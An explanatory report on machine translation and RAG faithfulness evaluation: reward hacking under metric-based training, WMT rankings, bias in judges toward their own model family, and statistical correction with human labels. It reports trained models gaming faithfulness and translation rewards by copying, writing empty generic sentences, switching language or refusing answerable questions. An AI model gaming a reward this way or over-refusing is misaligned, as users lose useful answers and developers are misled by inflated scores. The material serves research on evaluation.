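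Some failures were less obvious. In one example, the source says that two American sports bodies want to make gymnastics as safe as possible. The Chinese output adds an unsupported claim that athletes will be able to concentrate on training without worrying about safety. MetricX gave this output a better score than the three other faulty outputs in the paper's illustration. A faithfulness judge used as a reward might also fail to penalise this kind of addition.

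Liu and colleagues reduced the problem with two extra checks. A language identification program gives any translation in the wrong language the lowest reward. A second program matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, and the reward falls if the model leaves out or adds something. The table shows the effect of each check. The last two columns are averages for translation from seven languages, with xCOMET giving its lowest score to any output in the wrong language.

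| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The human references averaged 62 tokens. With only the language check, the model still wrote translations that were much too long. BLEU was lower than before training, but xCOMET was 5 points higher. A developer who had used xCOMET as the independent check would have stopped there and missed the length problem.

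Liu and colleagues used BLEU to decide how much weight to give the word-matching check. As they increased the weight from 0 to 20, BLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7 on a separate set of sentences, while xCOMET and MetricX scores worsened slightly. They chose 20, partly because training had directly targeted a trained metric and might have inflated the scores of trained metrics. BLEU was useful because its mistakes differ from MetricX's.

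The repaired reward may also have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used the same language identification program in the reward and in the evaluation, so the model could have learned to produce text that the program identifies as the correct language but a speaker would not. But they also asked people to compare the translations.

### Translations that people preferred

Annotators compared the original model with the one trained using both checks in two language pairs. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42 per cent of cases, rated the two equal in 34 per cent and preferred the original in 24 per cent. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51, 39 and 10 per cent. Liu and colleagues had therefore improved the model using a reward that had ruined it when used alone.

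Some earlier attempts succeeded. In 2021 Freitag, Grangier and colleagues used BLEURT for minimum Bayes risk decoding, and human raters judged the results significantly better than ordinary output, even though their BLEU scores were lower. Pombal and colleagues cite this work and three other studies in which people preferred translations chosen with quality metrics. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) trained translation systems using a quality estimation model in place of human preferences, and human raters confirmed the improvement.

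These results are consistent with the evidence of interference. In the simple model with 20 candidates, the translations improved by 1.32 points, although the metric showed a gain of 2.64. A developer who wants better translations should be pleased with that improvement, but it would be a mistake to compare the inflated score with that of a rival who had not used the metric.

### The 2025 rankings

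WMT's organisers faced this problem in their annual ranking of translation systems. In August 2025 they published a ranking based on automatic scores, mainly to help participating teams write their papers. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that it might favour systems that used reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

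The organisers had tried to reduce the bias by combining five scores with equal weight. Three came from trained metrics (MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi) and two from language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, prompted as judges. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledged that the trained metrics tend to agree with one another. They also noted that some teams had used the same judging method as a training reward.

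Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first on automatic metrics in every language pair but one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated.

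There was already a hint of this in the separate scores. The table compares the two systems in two of the language pairs. MetricX scores here are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| | CometKiwi | MetricX | xCOMET | GPT-4.1 judge | Command A judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.5 | 0.639 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | −6.2 | 0.574 | 91.5 | 83.8 |
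| Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Egyptian Arabic: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | −7.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 79.5 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini in both languages, while both judges scored Gemini higher. The trained metrics supplied three of the five scores, so the average also put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead. The judges agreed with the later human evaluation, but that doesn't make them a safe replacement for the trained metrics, because they may have had their own bias towards text from large language models.

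The one exception to Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead was Bhojpuri, where it came 21st of 35 systems. The organisers doubted that trained metrics were reliable for that language and ranked the systems by a version of chrF alone. Shy-hunyuan-MT may simply have been weak in Bhojpuri. The lack of trained metrics doesn't by itself explain the low rank, because the organisers used the same method for Maasai, where Shy-hunyuan-MT must have come first.

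Interference is a likely cause of the gap between the two rankings, but the rankings alone don't prove it. The metrics also had to score whole paragraphs, although researchers had mostly tested them on sentences. The human ratings were noisy in some languages too, with a correlation between two raters' scores for the same passages of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system for its size. Among the "constrained" systems, which had to be open and have at most 20 billion parameters, it was the best overall and in the top group for ten language pairs. WMT recommended it to the following year's participants as a starting point.

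### Human evaluation of every system in 2026

The metrics also influenced the 2025 results less visibly, by determining which systems people would rate. For each language pair, the organisers took the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores, then added the best-scoring of the rest until they had about 18. Any system left out kept its automatic rank as its official result. If the metrics scored a system too low, people never rated it, even if they would have liked it. Microsoft had created the same problem by using BLEU to decide which new versions people should rate.

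This selection was made to save money. In 2025, English–Czech needed 326 ratings per system at about 80 seconds each, so every extra system would have taken an annotator around seven hours in that language pair alone.

In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the organisers would stop using automatic metrics to reduce the number of systems. They planned for people to evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, but reserved the right to drop the weakest unconstrained systems if far too many entered (WMT, 2026). They also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

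To make this affordable, the organisers planned to allocate the ratings as results came in. Under this "dynamic sampling", as WMT describes it, weaker systems gradually receive fewer ratings, leaving more for the strongest systems, which are the hardest to separate. The evaluation would also be contrastive, meaning that raters would compare different systems' translations. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) lists the findings paper under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which suggests that the organisers carried out the plan.

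Teams are still optimising. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a series of candidate translations, with a prompt to refine the earlier ones. Language-model judges then compare every pair of candidates, and the candidate with the most wins becomes the output. In tests on the 2025 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and taking the highest. Under the 2026 rules, people decide the official ranking, so a candidate that does well only with the language-model judges should gain the team nothing there.

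## How an answer can score as faithful without being better grounded

Some developers now train models on faithfulness scores, and they face the same problem as translation developers who tuned systems to a metric. A model can raise its score by making fewer mistakes, but also by copying sentences from the source, saying less, stating the obvious or declining to answer.

The hospital assistant's answer to the woman asking about her mother's stay scored 0.8, because the discharge letter supported four of its five claims but gave no amoxicillin dose. Any of these replies could score 1.0:

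- four sentences copied word for word from the letter
- "She had pneumonia"
- "Your mother was in hospital", which the woman knew when she asked
- "The letter doesn't contain that information", if the judge accepts refusals

An answer that kept the four supported claims but left out the dose would score 1.0, the same as the others.

### Copying from the source

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, worked out how much a model can gain by copying. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the source. All other sentences count as the model's own. Suppose the source supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the model's own, and a share ρ of all the sentences are copied. The faithfulness score is then

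R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

This is linear in ρ and increases whenever copied sentences are more reliable than the model's own, as they usually are. In about 131,000 sentences from RAGTruth, people marked errors in 12.2 per cent of the models' own sentences and 1.9 per cent of the copied ones, so s_a is 0.878 and s_c is 0.981. With these values, raising the copied share from 0.4 to 0.75 raises the score from 0.92 to 0.96.

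The share of unsupported sentences then drops from 8.1 to 4.5 per cent, which benefits people reading those answers. But 12.2 per cent of the sentences the model writes itself still contain errors. The model is no more reliable than before when a question requires it to combine several passages or explain them in simpler words.

Automatic checkers also favour text merely for resembling the source. Among sentences that models had written themselves, the checker used for training accepted 75 per cent of the third that least resembled the source and 91 per cent of the third that most resembled it. Some of that gap probably reflects real errors, since a model that departs further from the source has more chances to make them.

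### Training on the score

Pham and colleagues then trained several models with the share of supported sentences as the reward. They used eight answers per question, much as the MetricX experiments used eight translations per sentence. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need answers of a few sentences. "Obvious" is the percentage of the model's supported sentences that the checker accepts even when it is given only the question. Exact match is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

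| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Obvious sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| Reward, staying close to the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| The same, with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

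When trained on the reward alone, the model reached an almost perfect score by copying a few words and stopping. After training, 81 per cent of its answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15 per cent. Far fewer of its answers still contained what people were looking for.

Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to 99.8 through a different shortcut, which was to write generic sentences. The most frequent were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. The model copied very little, so monitoring only for copying would not have revealed the problem.

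A common defence is to penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. This kept copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and its answers became shorter and emptier. Pham and colleagues argue that no strength of this penalty would solve the problem. In theory, the best a model can do under the penalty is to write each answer *y* with a probability proportional to

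p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

where *p₀(y)* is the original model's probability of writing that answer and β is the strength of the penalty. At the strength used here, 0.04, an answer with a reward of 1.0 gains a factor of e^(0.1/0.04), or about 12, over one with a reward of 0.9. If β were ten times larger, the factor would be only 1.3. But the formula doesn't depend on how an answer earned its reward, so a stronger penalty holds back genuine improvements as much as copying.

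The copy penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set it to the gap between s_c and s_a, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell, but the model then declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. Its reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals. Ragas might not have accepted them, since it can count a refusal as an unsupported statement. Across all the experiments, a judge found that the source answered at least part of the question in 47 per cent of refusals under this method.

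Another method, which trains the model to prefer the better-supported of two answers, also increased copying. The share of copied words rose from 38.8 to 44.9 per cent even when both answers in each pair had copied equally.

### Giving credit only for the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues' proposed solution gives a sentence credit only if the model did not copy it, the checker does not accept it from the question alone, and the source supports it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others in the model's eight answers.

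That comparison matters because ordinary training treats every sentence in an answer alike. If an answer has a high reward, its copied and obvious sentences become more likely along with its well-grounded ones. Pham and colleagues checked this on the original models' answers and found that ordinary training would have reinforced 76 per cent of the well-grounded sentences it affected, but also 72 per cent of the copied ones and 59 per cent of the obvious ones.

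They tested the new method on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38 per cent, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by 46 per cent. Copying and refusals fell in every case. However, the method averaged 90.6 on the usual faithfulness measure, while training on that measure with the drift penalty averaged 92.7. A developer who compared the two methods by faithfulness score alone would have chosen the one that produced more refusals and fewer useful sentences.

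Human annotators mostly confirmed the improvement. In a test on one of the four models, annotators who didn't know which model had written a sentence found 24.8 per cent of the new method's sentences unsupported, against 33.2 per cent of the original model's. When they compared whole answers, they preferred the new method's answer in 28 of 75 pairs and the answer from training with the drift penalty in 14, and the rest were ties. They also preferred the new method to the original model by 22 to 12, but that difference could be due to chance.

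The new method has its own bias because it never rewards a refusal. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined, and in those cases a judge usually preferred the refusal. The method also counts a close paraphrase as the model's own sentence, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, and the rival methods were each trained only once, so it is uncertain how well the results would carry over to the largest systems.

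### When a quotation is the right answer

Copying is sometimes what a user needs. Suppose a tenant asks how to end her lease, and the clause requires "two months' written notice, ending on the last day of a rental period". If the assistant paraphrases this as "two months' notice", she might give notice by phone or in the middle of the month and owe more rent. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards already suit applications where people want quotations. They also cite a method that trains models to copy more so that they invent less.

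A faithfulness score is of limited use even when the assistant quotes the lease. A simple program can confirm without a judge that the quoted words are in the lease, but it is harder to tell whether they are the right words. The assistant might quote the landlord's notice period instead of the tenant's, or a clause that a later amendment replaced, and still score 1.0. A developer could have the assistant put quotations in quotation marks, check them by exact matching, and compute the faithfulness score only from the remaining sentences, so that it measures the assistant's own writing.

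### Leaving out what matters

To detect answers that say too little, a developer needs to know what they should have contained. *Precision* is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, which is the usual faithfulness score. *Recall*, or coverage, is the share of the relevant facts that the answer gives correctly. Researchers often combine them in their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

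Suppose the discharge letter contains eight facts the woman needs. A brief answer gives two of them and nothing else. A longer answer gives six and adds one unsupported claim.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Longer | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.80 |

The brief answer has the higher faithfulness score, but the longer one has twice the F1 score. F1 isn't always the better guide, though. A hospital might reasonably prefer the brief answer if the unsupported claim in the longer one is an invented dose.

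For most documents, nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts. Santillana's Formula 1 experiment avoided this problem, because software can derive every checkable fact about a decision from the timing data, such as the laps on which a driver stopped and the tyres fitted. The six models wrote in English, Spanish and Portuguese. These are the Portuguese results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
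|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Grok was the most precise model but covered less than half of the facts and came last by F1. Claude had the lowest precision and by far the highest F1. The other differences are small, and Grok's lead over GPT-5.5 in precision is negligible, so the meaningful change in ranking is Claude's move from last to first. The same thing happened in Spanish. In English, however, Grok covered 0.84 of the facts and had the best F1, so it isn't terse in general.

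Santillana also tested weather forecasts written from official records, and again the most precise model did not have the best F1. In English, Grok had the highest precision (0.945) but an F1 of 0.661, while DeepSeek had the lowest precision (0.864) and the highest F1 (0.857).

When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact they could support, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. It would be strange for that instruction to make a model leave out more. Santillana mentions that the scoring had at one stage counted failed calls to the claim-extraction program as answers with no facts, which briefly reversed a ranking. Rescoring corrected that error, but I would want someone to check the lowest recall figures by hand, including Grok's 0.46 in Portuguese. No human judges have done so yet.

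Models can also be optimized for coverage. Several small models that Santillana trained on template-generated explanations reached an F1 of about 0.98, higher than any of the six large models, largely by reproducing the template. The software also checked only the kinds of claim on its list, so one model had perfect precision even though it named a driver who didn't appear in its data and credited him with a change in the title fight.

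### Refusals

A score that counts only attempted answers has a similar weakness, as Vectara's leaderboard showed. Google's tests of factual knowledge, in which a model answers short questions from memory, are another example. They measure truth rather than faithfulness, but refusals affect both kinds of score in the same way. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini declined 67.6 per cent of the questions. It was right on 49.6 per cent of those it attempted, which ranked it seventh of 15 models, but on only 16.0 per cent of all the questions, which ranked it 14th.

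Counting every refusal as a failure also has a drawback, because a guess can then never score worse than a refusal. The best way to treat refusals depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A guess is harmless in a pub quiz, but refusing is much better than guessing when the question is about a drug dose. If a developer publishes the refusal rate next to the accuracy of attempted answers, readers can weigh the two themselves.

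### Judges that favour their own model family

A system can also score higher because the judge is a related model. The evidence that judges still give related systems higher scores is fairly strong, although researchers disagree about how much of the difference is favouritism.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The bias of a judge is

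average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank a model's answer fourth on average and the model itself ranks it second, its bias is 2 places. All eight judges ranked their own answers too high, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Random mistakes can't explain this, because they would pull the best answers down towards the middle, and Claude Opus 5, which wrote the highest-ranked answers overall, still ranked its own almost a place higher than the other judges did.

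Hiding the models' names doesn't reduce the bias much. On the same 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges were probably responding to style or to a shared idea of what a good answer contains.

GPT-5.6 Terra's raw scores for its own answers were 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges' scores, but it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than they did. It apparently scored all answers strictly, but its own less so. The study measured the overall quality of the answers, not their faithfulness. The doctors' review was incomplete, so nobody can yet say which judges were right.

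This bias is hard to measure because a model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simple comparison goes wrong, using four older families of open models. The Yi family's judge gave about 50 per cent of its votes to Yi's answers, the same as to other families' answers, so it looked unbiased. But Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, and the other judges gave them only 42 per cent. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers, judges from all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges also predicted text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

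In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no verdicts about a single criterion, the format closest to claim checking. They started with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although 97 per cent of its verdicts overall were correct. On the simpler instructions, the bias was statistically significant for only two judges. On medical conversations, it shifted scores by up to 10 points, but some judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, rated their own answers more harshly than those of other models. A panel of five judges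 reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Several studies found little or no such bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores and found no significant preference in any of three model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong pattern among its judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while the Qwen judge was harsher on its own.

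*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious objection. Earlier studies often took questions the judge had answered wrongly and counted how often it still chose its own answer. But a model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a right answer to it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B had seemed to favour its own wrong answers 33.5 per cent of the time, but it chose the substitutes even more often. In this comparison, about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, including 22.9 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B on general questions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly found that strong models often prefer their own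 answers because those answers are better, and that harmful bias persists mainly where the judge does the task badly.

This objection matters more for a theory of why judges err than for a leaderboard. Suppose two systems each make ten errors in 100 answers, and a judge is built on the first system. The judge misses half of the errors on questions it gets wrong itself and a tenth of the errors on other questions, whichever system made them. All ten of the first system's errors are on questions the judge gets wrong, so it reports five. Only five of the second system's errors are on those questions, so it reports seven. The first system looks better even though the judge has no preference for its own writing. Faithfulness judges probably have this problem too, since a model that misread a source when writing an answer may misread it in the same way when checking it.

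There is little direct evidence on faithfulness, and most of it is old. On FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues found that judges gave their own answers a 3.23 per cent advantage, which is large compared with the gaps between systems. After the relevance filter, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 80.0, 79.4 and 78.8. All three companies had a model on the first panel, so the advantages partly cancelled out. In the second version, if the Google and OpenAI judges each added three points to their own family's scores, systems from those two companies would gain 1.5 points over one from Anthropic. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing judges from families with no system in the comparison, or can at least check whether the ranking changes when each judge is left out.

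People can also manipulate judges on purpose, so if a system's developer had a stake in the result, a high score needs confirmation from a source other than the judge.

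## Combining judge scores with a sample of human labels

People can provide that confirmation by labeling a random sample of the answers. A statistical method then combines their labels with the judge's labels on the rest. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe this as a change in the purpose of automatic metrics, from replacing human judgment to reducing the number of human ratings needed for a given precision.

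Most developers apparently don't yet combine judge scores with human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's labels as the truth or rely on informal remedies, such as combining several prompts.

### Correcting the flag rate

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It reverses the earlier formula for the share of answers that a judge flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language-model judges:

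true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 5.75 per cent of a chatbot's answers, and its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its specificity 95 per cent. The true rate is then

(0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 0.01

so only 1 per cent of the answers are unsupported.

This works well in theory, but the developer has to know the specificity very precisely. An estimate of specificity from 500 supported answers labeled by people has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The correction multiplies this error by (1 − 0.01) / 0.75, so the final estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing that to 0.25 points would take about 13,000 supported answers.

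The developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. A random sample of about 505 answers would contain 500 supported ones, and the share that people labelled unsupported would have a standard error of only 0.44 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the error rate directly.

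The correction is more useful when errors are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares a corrected judge with human labels alone and finds that the corrected judge's advantage is greatest when the true rate is near one half. If half of the chatbot's answers were unsupported, 500 labels split equally between supported and unsupported answers would give a standard error of about 1.9 points with the corrected judge and 2.2 points with the labels alone.

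A weak judge makes the denominator small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. The poor judge in the four-chatbot example had a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent, which gives a denominator of 0.2. The correction therefore multiplies any error in the judge's flag rate by five.

The corrected rate can also be negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged which of 65,704 pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it had correctly recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false alarm rate was 3.2 per cent, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the share of pairs judged similar was lower than that. But three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate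 from about 1 to 9 per cent. If GPT-5.4 judged 5 per cent of pairs similar, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than 4 per cent. To allow for this, the researchers recomputed the correction 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, and reported the resulting intervals.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. The correction can't recover the true rate from a flag rate of zero, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative, which is slightly too strong. If a developer knew that the judge catches a fifth of the errors in such conversations, no flags in 1,000 of them would suggest a true rate below about 1.5 per cent. But the judge may miss every error of a kind that nobody has tested it on.

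### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses what the labels show about the error rate. People label a random sample of the answers, the judge labels all of them, and the estimate is

judge's flag rate on the other answers + (people's rate on the sample − judge's flag rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge labels 100,000 answers and flags 5.75 per cent of them as unsupported. People label 1,000 of the answers and find 12 unsupported, while the judge flagged 60 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate on the sample is therefore 4.8 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate for all the answers is 5.75 − 4.8 = 0.95 per cent.

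The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, even if it flags answers by coin toss. Because the sample is random, the judge's flag rate on it is on average the same as on the other answers. The two judge terms therefore cancel out on average, which leaves the human rate.

A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier. If the true rate is 1 per cent, 1,000 human labels alone give a standard error of 0.31 points, but the formula above gives 0.70, because the number of false alarms in the sample varies a lot by chance. A later version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

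people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on the other answers − judge's flag rate on the sample)

If λ is 0, this is the human estimate, and if λ is 1, it is the original formula. The best λ here is about 0.14, which gives an estimate of 1.2 + 0.14 × (5.75 − 6.0), or about 1.17 per cent, with a standard error of 0.30 percentage points. With the best λ, adding the judge's scores can never make the estimate less precise than human labels alone, but here it hardly improves the precision.

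If the judge labels far more answers than people do, the share of human labels that it saves is approximately

r²

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81 per cent of the labels, but a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9 per cent. The next table shows the saving for four judges at different true error rates. For gpt-6-sol and pplx, it uses their sensitivity and specificity on RAGTruth.

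| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Saving at 30% errors | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 71.2% | 36% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| pplx | 68.5% | 96.8% | 51% | 44% | 11% | 1.3% |
| Judge in the example | 80% | 95% | 59% | 46% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Imaginary | 90% | 99.9% | 86% | 88% | 81% | 43% |

When errors and flags are both rare, the saving is close to the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. At a true error rate of 1 per cent, the judge in the example catches 80 per cent of the errors, but only 14 per cent of its flags are correct, so the saving is about 11 per cent.

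A developer can use r² to work out how many human labels a study needs. Estimating a rate of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes about 1,580 human labels without a judge and about 1,420 with this one. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides sample-size formulas. They require an estimate of how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones, so a developer without earlier data would need to run a pilot study first.

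### Savings on translation metrics

Gao and colleagues adapted the method to the question that translation developers usually ask, which is how much better one system is than another. For each passage they take the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores. The estimate is then

average human difference on the sample + λ × (average metric difference on the other passages − average metric difference on the sample)

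The share of human labels saved is again the squared correlation, here between the two systems' differences in human scores and their differences in metric scores. Gao and colleagues call the average of this saving over all pairs of systems the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and 1,098 to 1,955 passages. People had rated every translation, so the researchers could hide most of the ratings and check the estimates against the full set. In each trial they used human ratings for 20 to 200 passages and metric scores for 800 more.

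When Gao and colleagues used only the scores from the judge GEMBA, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30 per cent of the time. As the theory predicts, combining GEMBA scores with human ratings raised this to nearly 95 per cent and still gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone.

The savings were modest, however:

| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving | Best saving without a reference | BLEU |
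|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | MetricX | 15.5% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| 2022 English–Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| 2022 Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| 2023 Japanese–English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 2024 Czech–Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

Versions of GEMBA saved 6 to 9 per cent on the three datasets from 2023 and 2024. A current model would probably do better, since these versions are at least two years old.

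A metric can rank whole systems very well and still save almost no human ratings. On the Japanese–English data, BLEU's system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.94, but using BLEU would have saved only 1.6 per cent of the ratings. The saving depends on how well the metric predicts human ratings of single passages, where its errors don't average out. The metric that ranks systems best may also not save the most ratings. On the English–German data, an older version of COMET came first by soft pairwise accuracy but tenth by ratings saved.

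Having people rate both systems' translations of the same passages often reduces the number of human ratings needed by more than any metric does. Without this pairing, some of the difference between the systems' average ratings arises because one system got harder passages. Based on the variances that Gao and colleagues report, pairing alone reduced the number of ratings needed by about 14 to 64 per cent, and it saved more ratings than the best metric on five of the six datasets.

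Pairing also makes the metric less useful. Metrics correlated less well with the difference between two systems than with the scores of either one because, as in WMT's segment-level test, identifying difficult passages doesn't help. The percentage of ratings saved is probably smallest for systems that are close in quality, since the differences between their translations tend to be small and hard to predict. But close pairs also need the most ratings, so the number saved can be larger. For example, saving 5 per cent of 4,000 ratings means 200 fewer ratings, while saving 15 per cent of 100 means only 15 fewer.

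The usual significance test is unreliable with very few labels. In simulations of two equally good systems, with 20 human ratings and a metric that correlated strongly with them, it gave a significant result in up to 12.3 per cent of trials instead of the intended 5 per cent. A permutation test, like the one used in soft pairwise accuracy, stayed close to 5 per cent.

### When the judge is no better than the system

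A judge can save only a limited share of the human labels, however many labels it produces itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a system gives 10 unsupported answers in 100, and a judge mislabels 10 in 100. The judge's mistakes do the least harm if it catches every unsupported answer and wrongly flags ten sound ones. Even then, only half of its 20 flags are correct, and the squared correlation is 0.44. If the system and the judge improve at the same pace, the squared correlation in this best case approaches 0.5 but never reaches it.

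For faithfulness, we compare the share of answers that the judge mislabels with the share that are unsupported. Checking an answer may well be easier than writing one, so a judge could be more accurate than the system even if the same model does both jobs. But if 1 per cent of the answers are unsupported, the judge has to label more than 99 per cent correctly to avoid the limit. The imaginary judge in the table of savings does this when 1 per cent are unsupported, and it saves 81 per cent of the labels. When 0.1 per cent are unsupported, it mislabels slightly more answers than the system gets wrong, and the saving drops to 43 per cent.

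Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Using a judge saved more than half of the labels only when one of the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

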